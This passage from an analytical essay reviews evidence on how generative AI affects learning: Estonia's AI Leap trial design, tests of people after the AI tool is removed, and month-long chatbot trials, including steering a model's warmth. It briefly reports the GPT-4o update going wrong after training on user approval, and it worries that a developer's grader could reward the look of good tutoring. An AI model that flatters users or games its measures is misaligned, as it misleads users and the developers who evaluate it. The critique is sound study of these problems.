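The square root is the uncertainty in the difference between the averages of two groups of N/2 students. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives the smallest effect that the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. That smallest effect is about 0.04 SD for 20,000 students and about 0.06 SD for 9,000.

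For comparison, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 572 Nottingham students studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes and then took an exam without help. Those with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 standard deviations (SD) above those without AI, a difference the trial could not distinguish from zero. Because the students were split into three groups, the trial could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.3 SD or larger.

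Assigning students one by one is awkward in a school because friends share answers, and a teacher who redesigns the homework for app users usually redesigns it for the whole class. In the foundation's spring survey, 71% of teachers had changed homework because of AI. Researchers can reduce this spillover by assigning whole schools to the app or to the comparison group, but doing so makes the estimates much less precise.

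The cost arises because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. They share teachers, and often neighbourhoods and family backgrounds, so testing a hundred students at one school yields less information than testing a hundred from all over the country. The intra-school correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With m students per school:

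effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

We assume that ρ is 0.1, an illustrative value and not a figure from the trial. Estonia's 20,000 students are in schools with about 130 participants each, so we divide 20,000 by 13.9 and get an effective sample of about 1,440. The smallest detectable effect rises to about 0.15 SD.

Adding students at the same schools would hardly help. If the 9,000 students in Visak's slides are spread evenly over all 154 schools, the smallest detectable effect is still about 0.15 SD, and if they fill only 69 schools, it is 0.22. To detect a loss of 0.05 SD by assigning whole schools, researchers would need about 1,340 schools, but Estonia has only 156 upper secondary schools. If earlier test scores explained half of the variation both within and between schools, adjusting for them would lower the smallest detectable effect from 0.15 SD to about 0.10.

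Low use makes an effect even harder to detect. If 29% of the app group use the app, as in May, and nobody in the comparison group does, the average effect across the app group is 29% of the effect on users. To produce a detectable average of 0.15 SD, the app would have to change its users' scores by about half an SD, which is a lot to expect from a homework tool. Even if researchers assigned 20,000 students individually, the effect on users would have to be about 0.14 SD to be detectable.

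So the trial can probably detect a moderate effect. But a null result would be only weak evidence against the very small losses that matter across a population, unless the researchers assigned people individually and most of them used the app.

### The comparison group already had ChatGPT

Most of these students used commercial chatbots before AI Leap offered them anything. Apolitical puts the share between 64% and 90%. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) cites a survey in which 90% of upper secondary students had already used AI for learning in early 2024. Researchers call a comparison group contaminated when its members get the treatment, or something close to it, from elsewhere.

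Contamination can hide harm as well as benefit. Suppose that ordinary chatbot use lowers a student's unaided performance by 0.10 SD and that the Estonian app does no harm. Suppose also that 80% of the comparison group use ordinary chatbots, but only 60% of the app group do because some have switched to the app. The average loss would be 0.08 SD in the comparison group and 0.06 SD in the app group. The difference of 0.02 SD is too small to detect even with 20,000 students assigned individually. The researchers would report no clear difference even though both groups had lost ground.

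The programme's leaders thought that chatbots could no longer be avoided and that a ban would not be credible. They feared that doing nothing would widen the gap between students who use AI to push ahead and students who let it do their thinking. Visak describes the app as "a pedagogically guided alternative to widely used commercial AI models". For a school choosing between guided and unguided use, a comparison group that already uses chatbots is the right one, because it shows what students would otherwise be doing. But it can't be used to measure how the arrival of chatbots affected students.

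A trial planned in England would separate these questions better. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes a comparison of pupils revising for science with a chatbot in guided mode, with the same kind of chatbot in standard mode, or without AI. Pupils will take an unaided test one to two weeks later. However, the trial covers only a short revision session, which is very different from a year of homework.

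### A developer that helps to write the test

OpenAI supplies the app, helps run the trial and helped build the instruments. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a Durham University blog post, is openly cynical about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works.

The suspicion is reasonable for the parts of the suite that grade chats. If OpenAI instructs an app to ask guiding questions and then scores it with a grader that rewards good tutoring, the app should score well whether or not anyone learns. The GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way, when OpenAI trained the model on users' approval and then treated that approval as evidence of success.

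OpenAI argues in its defence that exams and essays over a short period miss much of what matters. A student's recall might improve while persistence or creative problem solving gets worse, and an exam in the subject would show only the improvement. Detailed records of how students work with the app also have to come from the app. The company has university partners, uses third-party tests for the cognitive measures and intends to release the suite publicly.

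I think this is a reason to use the chat data to explain a result rather than as the result itself. The conflict of interest would matter much less if the universities controlled the analysis and chose an exam or a third-party test as the main outcome before seeing any data. Google, like OpenAI, studies its own products. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes the company's eight-week trial of its Gemini tutor with 1,763 students in 12 schools. In the English trials, by contrast, universities and research organisations will do the testing.

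### Twelve risks and a better yardstick

The foundation also commissioned an independent risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The team worked from 22 January to 30 June 2026, so it started as students were about to get the app and finished months after the release. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* sets out 12 risks in three areas:

- Education: the app may not serve the agreed goals of Estonian schooling, may undermine honest assessment, may weaken the relationship between teacher and student, and may exhaust teachers with more change. Schools may also lack the means to meet their legal duties.
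- Society: the app may neglect Estonian language and culture, convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state, or lead students to treat AI as human and withdraw from people.
- Technology and governance: data may leak, prices may rise and the service may fail, while a home-built alternative might be of lower quality and less secure.

The experts drew on documents and interviews, and they stress that these harms may never happen. They give weaker independent reasoning no separate heading, though it would fit under the goals of schooling. They also leave out the loss of shared facts, unless we count the worries about culture and values. Nothing that OpenAI or Apolitical describes in the trial would measure that loss.

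The assessment's first recommendation is to judge the app by whether it supports deep learning, students' all-round development and teachers' professionalism. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) adds that the working group wants regular checks of the programme's real effects on learning, teachers' work, equality, and language and culture.

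That is a better measure than the targets in Visak's slides, which cover accounts, monthly use and satisfaction. Students complain that the app asks too many questions, and they may be right. The plan for 2026/27 includes "more flexible behaviour", though Visak doesn't connect this to the complaints. But the questions are the whole reason for having a separate app, and a version that asks fewer could improve all three figures while teaching less. It would also change the treatment while the researchers are still studying it.

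### Expansion before the findings

The programme grew on a schedule set before any student used the app. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the EU's education information network, reports a plan to add another 38,000 students in 2026. TI-Hüpe's *For whom and when* divides them into 10,000 new tenth-graders and 28,000 vocational students. The expansion went ahead that autumn without any findings from the trial. Visak compared the rollout to "building a plane while it's flying" in an interview with Thian (*Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*).

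The programme covered the whole country from the start mainly for fairness, so that access would not depend on which school a student attended. Vocational schools joined a year later, partly out of caution and partly because they had recently moved to four-year courses with more general subjects. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that some of their heads were annoyed at the wait, and that Visak knew of no vocational school that did not want to join.

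Another argument for going ahead is that most of these students will use a chatbot anyway, so the expansion does harm only if the app is worse than ordinary ChatGPT, not just worse than no AI. But the foundation could have learned more from the expansion by drawing lots to decide which vocational schools started in 2026 and which in 2027. Every school would still have had the app within a year, and researchers would have had a new comparison group in the meantime. A staggered release can be informative even without randomisation, as Facebook's spread across American colleges was.

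The foundation is more cautious with younger children. Laura Kalda, its chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that it was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). She explained that children of that age are not yet expected to have the necessary critical thinking skills. Teachers in basic schools, which take pupils up to grade 9, are getting AI tools and training, but their pupils are not getting the app. Some people in Estonia consider this too passive, and Visak concedes that basic-school pupils already use AI on a massive scale. While the foundation waits, these pupils are using ordinary AI tools instead of the guided app.

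It is also unclear how much the foundation will learn about young children by waiting, because the students in the trial are 16 to 18. A tool that helps a seventeen-year-old plan an essay could still hinder a ten-year-old who has never planned one. Evidence from elsewhere may fill part of the gap. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 causal studies of AI in education, up from 20 in its March review. Two of the English trials planned for 2027 will also test pupils in Year 9, who are 13 or 14.

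## Doctors, students and writers tested without the AI they had used

Estonia's results are still to come, but smaller studies have used removal tests, in which people work with an AI tool for a while and then do a similar task without it.

When people are tested with an AI tool, their scores measure the person and the tool together. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University wrote marketing recommendations. Those who had ChatGPT while they wrote scored almost a full point higher on a five-point scale, but we don't know whether they would have done better or worse than the others without it.

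### Losing a skill and never gaining it

A poor score without the AI can mean that people have lost a skill they once had, or that they never gained one they would otherwise have learned. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey in lung medicine, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of abilities doctors already had.

Suppose two groups score 60 out of 100 on a first test, and then one practises with AI and the other without. The group without AI ends at 70. The AI group has lost ability if it ends at 52, but if it ends at 63 it has improved by less than it could have. It would be behind in both cases, so researchers need the first test to distinguish a loss from a smaller gain. They also need the comparison group, because without it a rise from 60 to 63 would look like a success.

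People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so failing to learn a skill may be harder to fix than losing one. Pupils and trainees are mainly the ones at risk of failing to learn, but anyone who was once good at something can lose the skill. Scores on tests taken without AI also depend on how hard people try, and some of the studies below may have measured effort more than ability.

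### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a user could just type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%, a gap of 0.45 SD. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the control group.

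The researchers' exclusion rule probably inflated this gap. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that check without being able to do fractions. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this. The researchers tested 667 people on three easy problems before anyone had AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to those problems, and took it away when the AI group lost its AI. The gap shrank to 0.20 SD (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been chance. A third experiment, with 201 people and reading comprehension questions, found a gap of 0.42 SD, and the AI group skipped 8% of the questions against 1%.

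The researchers assigned people at random, so we can be fairly confident that the assistant caused the drop. People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group had more likely practised less on the harder problems or become less willing to work through them. Everyone received the same pay however many problems they solved, so effort was optional. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

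In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave participants a proper test beforehand, which makes the result easier to interpret. They asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using logical clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes during which some of them could request help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose in every group, by 1.95 in the group without help, by 1.66 where the deduction was large and by 1.32 where it was small.

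If cheap help had any effect here, it slowed learning rather than destroying a skill. Even that is uncertain, because the difference between cheap help and no help is statistically significant only by a lenient test. When Wu and colleagues used people's middle-phase scores to predict their final unaided scores, the predictions were too high for those who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't. An employer or teacher who judged people by their assisted work would misjudge their unaided ability in the same way.

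### A week, six weeks and a semester

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Contractor and Reyes, reports a benefit from access to AI. In the study, 211 Middlebury College students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about 70% of that group did. On an immediate unaided test, the students with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest. On a surprise unaided test a week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, scoring roughly 54% against 50%.

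The evidence that the gain lasted is weak. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.25 SD immediately and 0.27 SD a week later, so the one-week estimate has already come down. Some students with AI access also admitted breaking the rules on the first test. Excluding them gives an immediate gain of 0.15 to 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identify the rule-breakers. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

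All the students also had the same time limit, and nearly all used most of it, so the experiment measures how much students learn from a given amount of study. At home, a student whose assistant finishes the essay in five minutes may well stop studying.

Of the randomised studies here, the one with the longest delay found the opposite. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 business students to study artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or with traditional methods only. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the answers right and the other group 68.5%, a very large effect of 0.68 SD.

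However, Barcaui's statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 students took that test, so some of the gap may be due to who turned up. Barcaui's students also worked on their own with little guidance, while proctors supervised Contractor and Reyes's students, which might partly explain why the two trials' results differ. The two trials don't settle whether ordinary ChatGPT helps or harms a student who studies with it once or for a few weeks.

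In the best-known field experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 1,000 Turkish high-school students to three groups for a semester of mathematics practice. One group used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, another used a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and the third had no AI. Compared with no AI, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on the unaided exam by 17%, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). The tutoring version removed at least part of this harm. Contractor and Reyes put its advantage over the plain chatbot at 0.18 standard deviations on the later test.

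These students were still learning the material, so the loss probably means they learned less of it. The experiment measured a causal effect in real classrooms. It also shows how misleading assisted scores can be, since a school that looked only at the practice sessions would have bought the plain chatbot. The experiment ended with the semester, so it can't show whether the gap would have closed or widened.

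Help with homework can also leave exam results unchanged. In a university course on mathematical proof, researchers randomly gave 75 students early access to an AI support system and gave 78 others access later (*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, 2026). Early access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points. On the midterm that followed, taken without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, finds no significant difference on the next midterm either. With so few students, a moderate effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

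### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Doctors provide the most direct evidence about losing an old skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots in the video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some examinations. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If the patients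 in the two periods were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six more people per hundred.

But the patients may not have been alike. Nobody assigned the doctors or the examinations at random, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never got AI. If staff tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have a growth, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed to the decline. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

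A newer study did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the seven less experienced doctors, that share rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients in each phase, the rate after removal was no better or worse than the rate before AI. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

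The Polish study measured doctors while they were still using AI in other examinations, and the Norwegian study measured them after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be more reassuring for a hospital whose system breaks down for a month than for one that uses AI in half its examinations indefinitely.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. They may have paid it little attention, which would have given them little opportunity to become dependent on it. The study was also too small to rule out harm, because its margin of error for these doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors would have improved anyway with two years of extra practice, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise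 the same problem about Okumura and colleagues (2026), who followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in their unaided examinations.

We can't infer much from this about trainees who learn with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, in which AI helped these doctors find more adenomas while it was on. The review identifies their unaided performance after training with AI as the priority for future research.

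### Four months of essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attracted far more public attention. The researchers assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. Each group of 18 wrote in three sessions. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. They also reported that the ChatGPT users who later wrote alone did not fully catch up, and called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

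The study took four months, but each person wrote with the assigned tool in only three sessions, a few hours in total. Its only test of taking the tool away involved part of a group of 18 people.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on* *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They also find that *Your Brain on ChatGPT* reports contradictory results for the fourth session, stating in one place that people who had switched away from ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who had switched to it, and in another that they quoted them less accurately. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining clearly how they guarded against chance findings. Participants in the fourth session also wrote on topics they had seen before, which could explain some of the changes.

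Stanković and colleagues point out that having fewer "significant connections" doesn't mean a brain is less active, because the term describes a comparison between groups. Poor quoting is also weak evidence of harm. Someone who didn't compose a sentence has little reason to remember it, so failing to quote it doesn't show whether they could compose one later. The study justifies a larger one, but it should have almost no influence on a launch decision.

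### Three years of mathematics homework

Rismanchian and colleagues analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that students use for coursework and college placement tests. Their study covers the longest period of those described here and was not an experiment. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but most graph problems on the platform require the student to drag points on the screen. If students are using AI, the records for the two kinds of problem should diverge after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

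Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, and did not change detectably among ten-year-olds. On placement tests, the difference in speed between the two kinds of problem appeared only when students were unsupervised.

In 6,698 answers that students gave under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a problem right, about 53% would now. The margin of error is wide, from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were getting help from AI.

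This pattern is hard to explain without AI, but Rismanchian and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that nothing else predicts all of it. The unsupervised results show that students use AI when they can, but the supervised decline could have a second cause. For instance, a general decline in reading would look similar, because word problems involve more reading than graph problems. The researchers didn't observe anyone using AI, and the homework data and the tests come from different students. Four of the researchers work for the company that owns the platform. Still, this is the best evidence so far that the harm in the Turkish experiment may also be occurring in ordinary use. Because each year brings different students, the harm would be that students fail to gain skills, not that any one student loses them.

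Correlations within a single course are much weaker evidence. *Argus* (2026) describes software that scores homework for signs of AI use. Students with the lowest AI-use scores averaged 73.6% on exams, and those with the highest averaged 42.5%. Struggling students have more reason to turn to AI, so we would expect such a gap even if AI did no harm.

### Answers, hints and who does the thinking

These studies may disagree largely because people asked the AI to do different things. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%.

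Some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers could come from differences between the people themselves, rather than from how they used the assistant. People in the AI group who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, though neither had any help. The simplest explanation is that people who ignored the assistant were already better at fractions or more determined. The three easy problems beforehand showed no clear difference between the groups, but they were probably too easy to reveal one.

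Assigning the style of help at random is more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered people towards using the same AI with more effort, for example through a prompt that withholds answers or a requirement to take notes. Four raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the other two, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in guidance than from ordinary ChatGPT, and written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't improve their exam results. The guided version of Althea also brought no lasting gain in judging news. So withholding answers often helps students learn, but a developer can't assume that it will.

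The amount of help may matter less than what the person does before asking for it. Wu and colleagues found that, after accounting for time spent working alone, the number of requests for help did not predict how much people improved. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people were asked to read conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. When people had 30 minutes, those who had a chatbot from the start wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents than those who began alone. When they had only 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start led to better essays. Some people still had the chatbot as they finished, so the essays did not test how well people write after losing it, but the result suggests that a product could invite users to make a first attempt when they aren't in a hurry.

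People can also use an answer-giving tool as a tutor. In the Middlebury experiment, 61% of the ChatGPT users only asked it to explain things or otherwise worked along with it, and only 9% had it do the work for them. Essays by this smaller group were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's on the day and slightly worse than the control group's a week later, when the students wrote without ChatGPT. The group probably had fewer than ten students, but we would expect this pattern.

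Hints may also have a long-term problem. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, asks whether professionals who reflect only when software prompts them are developing a habit of reflection. People learn to click past repeated questions, as they do with security warnings. If a better-designed assistant asks "what do you make of these sources?" every evening, its users may come to rely on its question instead of its answer. De Jong also notes that questions slow people down, so a company whose assistant asks them may lose customers to one whose assistant doesn't.

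### Why a ten-minute effect doesn't add up to a year

Few of the studies here are both long and randomised. None of them randomly assigned people to use AI for several months and then tested a skill they already had, as a study would need to do to measure deskilling from daily use. Trials of chatbot use lasting about a month come closer, but any claim about years of use is still an extrapolation.

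Simple multiplication gives absurd results. If ten minutes of help costs 0.20 SD, a year of daily use would cost 73 SD. What happens in reality depends on how much of the effect is left when the next session starts. Suppose that each day's use lowers unaided performance by e, and that a fraction r of the accumulated loss survives until the next day. The total loss then settles at

loss = e / (1 − r)

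Suppose e is 0.20 SD. If people recover fully overnight, r is 0 and the loss never exceeds 0.20 SD, however many years they use the assistant. If half the loss remains the next day, the total loss settles at 0.40 SD. If nine-tenths remains, the total reaches 2 SD, which would be disastrous. All three possibilities fit the fraction experiments equally well, because Liu and colleagues measured e but could not measure r.

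This formula is too simple because it assumes that every session does the same damage. People may learn to use the assistant more sensibly, or they may hand over more of their work as they come to trust it. But the formula suggests an easy improvement, which is to test half the participants immediately and the other half the next day. If the gap has vanished by then, it was mostly a temporary reluctance to make an effort. Benefits need the same scrutiny, because a gain of 0.28 SD from one session at Middlebury doesn't mean that a term of such sessions would add several SDs.

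Pooled results give little support for the idea that effects build up steadily with use. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other experiments on AI and learning, which showed an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of others), found no reliable relation between how long students used AI and how much it affected their learning. This could mean that duration doesn't matter, but it could equally mean that the studies differ too much in other ways for the relation to show.

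Longer experiments are also difficult because the AI being tested may be out of date before the results are ready. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equal immediate gains on practice for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, but it did not check whether the gains lasted for months, partly for this reason. De Jong asks what evidence should be enough to deploy a tool in the meantime, and what should be enough to decide against it. The two standards can differ. A ten-minute loss is too little to justify keeping an assistant off the market, but it is a good reason to start a six-month study.

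### Which skills are worth keeping

Some lost skills don't matter. Few people can extract a square root by hand, and hardly anybody minds. Critics can fairly object that if an assistant is always available and reliable, testing people without it measures their performance in a situation that rarely occurs.

One reply is that some simple skills are the foundation for others. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because a child who can't handle them will struggle with algebra. This reply works well for schools but applies less to adults who finished algebra long ago.

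For adults, the more important reply is that people need some skill to check the AI. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models this mathematically, using its title term for work that people produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct themselves. In the model, the same ability lets people reason unaided and notice mistakes. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), about people who write software with AI, similarly argues that non-experts lack the background knowledge to judge what the AI gives them. Expertise may also help people learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

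The reply has limits, because checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Someone who has forgotten how to solve an equation can still check a solution by substituting it back in. People can also check an assistant against another source or a second assistant, though this fails if both make the same mistake. As assistants become more accurate, human checks become less valuable for routine questions, but the remaining errors may be the hardest for a non-expert to see.

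The skill most worth protecting is the ability to tell when the assistant is wrong, and testing people without the assistant measures it only indirectly. Researchers could measure it directly by giving long-term users and a comparison group the same AI answers, some with planted errors, and counting how many errors each group catches. This would be a fairer test for someone who asks the assistant about a headline every evening. It would not penalise them for leaving routine checks to a reliable tool, but it would show whether they could still catch a wrong answer.

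## Month-long randomised trials of chatbot use

A month is long enough for people to form habits and for the novelty of a chatbot to wear off, so month-long trials can reveal effects that a ten-minute experiment with fraction problems can't. Most of these trials measure loneliness and attachment, and only one of those below measures reasoning. The others are still useful because a slow change in mood is about as hard to detect as a slow change in judgement, and they show which trial designs can detect gradual effects.

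### Nine groups, all using ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that begins to resemble an addiction.

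None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, but this rules out only large effects. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.22 SD by the usual rule of thumb, or somewhat less if the researchers adjust for participants' starting scores.

The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, released in March 2025, did report differences between conditions after controlling for how long each person used the chatbot. The researchers dropped these findings from the revised version that October. Controlling for usage can undo the random assignment. Suppose the engaging voice leads people to talk for longer. Among people who talked for ten minutes a day, the text users would then tend to be keener to use the chatbot than the voice users, some of whom talked that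 long only because of the voice. If keener people also tend to be lonelier, text will look harmful even if it has no effect.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but largely let participants decide how much to use it, so this result doesn't establish that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. OpenAI describes the links as "not causal".

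Heavy chatbot use could be linked to loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect. For example, a fifth of the participants might go through a break-up or lose a job during the month. They might talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day while everybody else talks for five, and end the month 0.5 SD lonelier than the rest because of what happened to them. Heavy users would then look 0.5 SD worse off. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't help, because the break-ups and job losses came later. Even if the chatbot comforted these people a little, reducing the gap to 0.4 SD, heavy use would still appear harmful.

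There is some evidence that people turn to chatbots because they feel isolated. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use did predict more loneliness. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* explains, this was an exploratory study of people's natural use, so even the order of events can't settle the cause. For example, someone may start using a chatbot because they expect to be lonely later.

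*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), the trial's companion paper, uses OpenAI's records to follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. But these people also chose how much to use it, so even the longer records can't show whether heavier use does harm. To find out, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for instance by capping one random group at ten minutes a day and leaving another uncapped.

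The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If ChatGPT made all nine groups lonelier by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal it. Changes in everyone's scores over the four weeks wouldn't help much either, since the season, the news or the repeated questionnaires could also have caused them. So we can learn little from the trial about whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier, but we can conclude that a voice or a personal topic probably doesn't make a large difference over a month.

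### Setting a model's warmth like a dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot's personality the way drug researchers test doses of a medicine. They gave different groups different strengths of it and plotted the results against the strength. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran two trials with 3,534 people. Of these, 2,028 signed up for four weeks of conversations, and the other 1,506 had a single session.

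The "dose" was how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, by joking, claiming feelings and experiences of its own, or showing an interest in the person. To control it, the researchers took Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, and trained it on pairs of replies, one friendly and one formal. The training left the model itself alone and produced a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal numbers as it processed a conversation:

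steered state = ordinary state + λ × vector

Here λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model is at its warmest, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Before the month-long trial, the researchers ran a separate study in which 297 people rated conversations at different values of λ. Perceived warmth rose roughly linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. The researchers also simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation. The steered model's score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given their personality through written instructions. This stability matters in a long trial because a participant who persuades a cold chatbot to be friendly has in effect switched groups.

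The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each setting. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

The trial tested five doses of warmth, and people liked a moderately warm model best and felt most attached to it. The effects peaked at about λ = 0.5 and weakened at 1, so a trial that compared only the coldest and warmest models would have underestimated the effects of warmth. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

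### Liking it less and wanting it more

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people found the warm models less engaging than before and partly because they had grown to like the cold ones. People never found the warm models more helpful. Early ratings therefore exaggerate how much people will like a warmer model later, which is a problem for anyone who judges an update by a few days of ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

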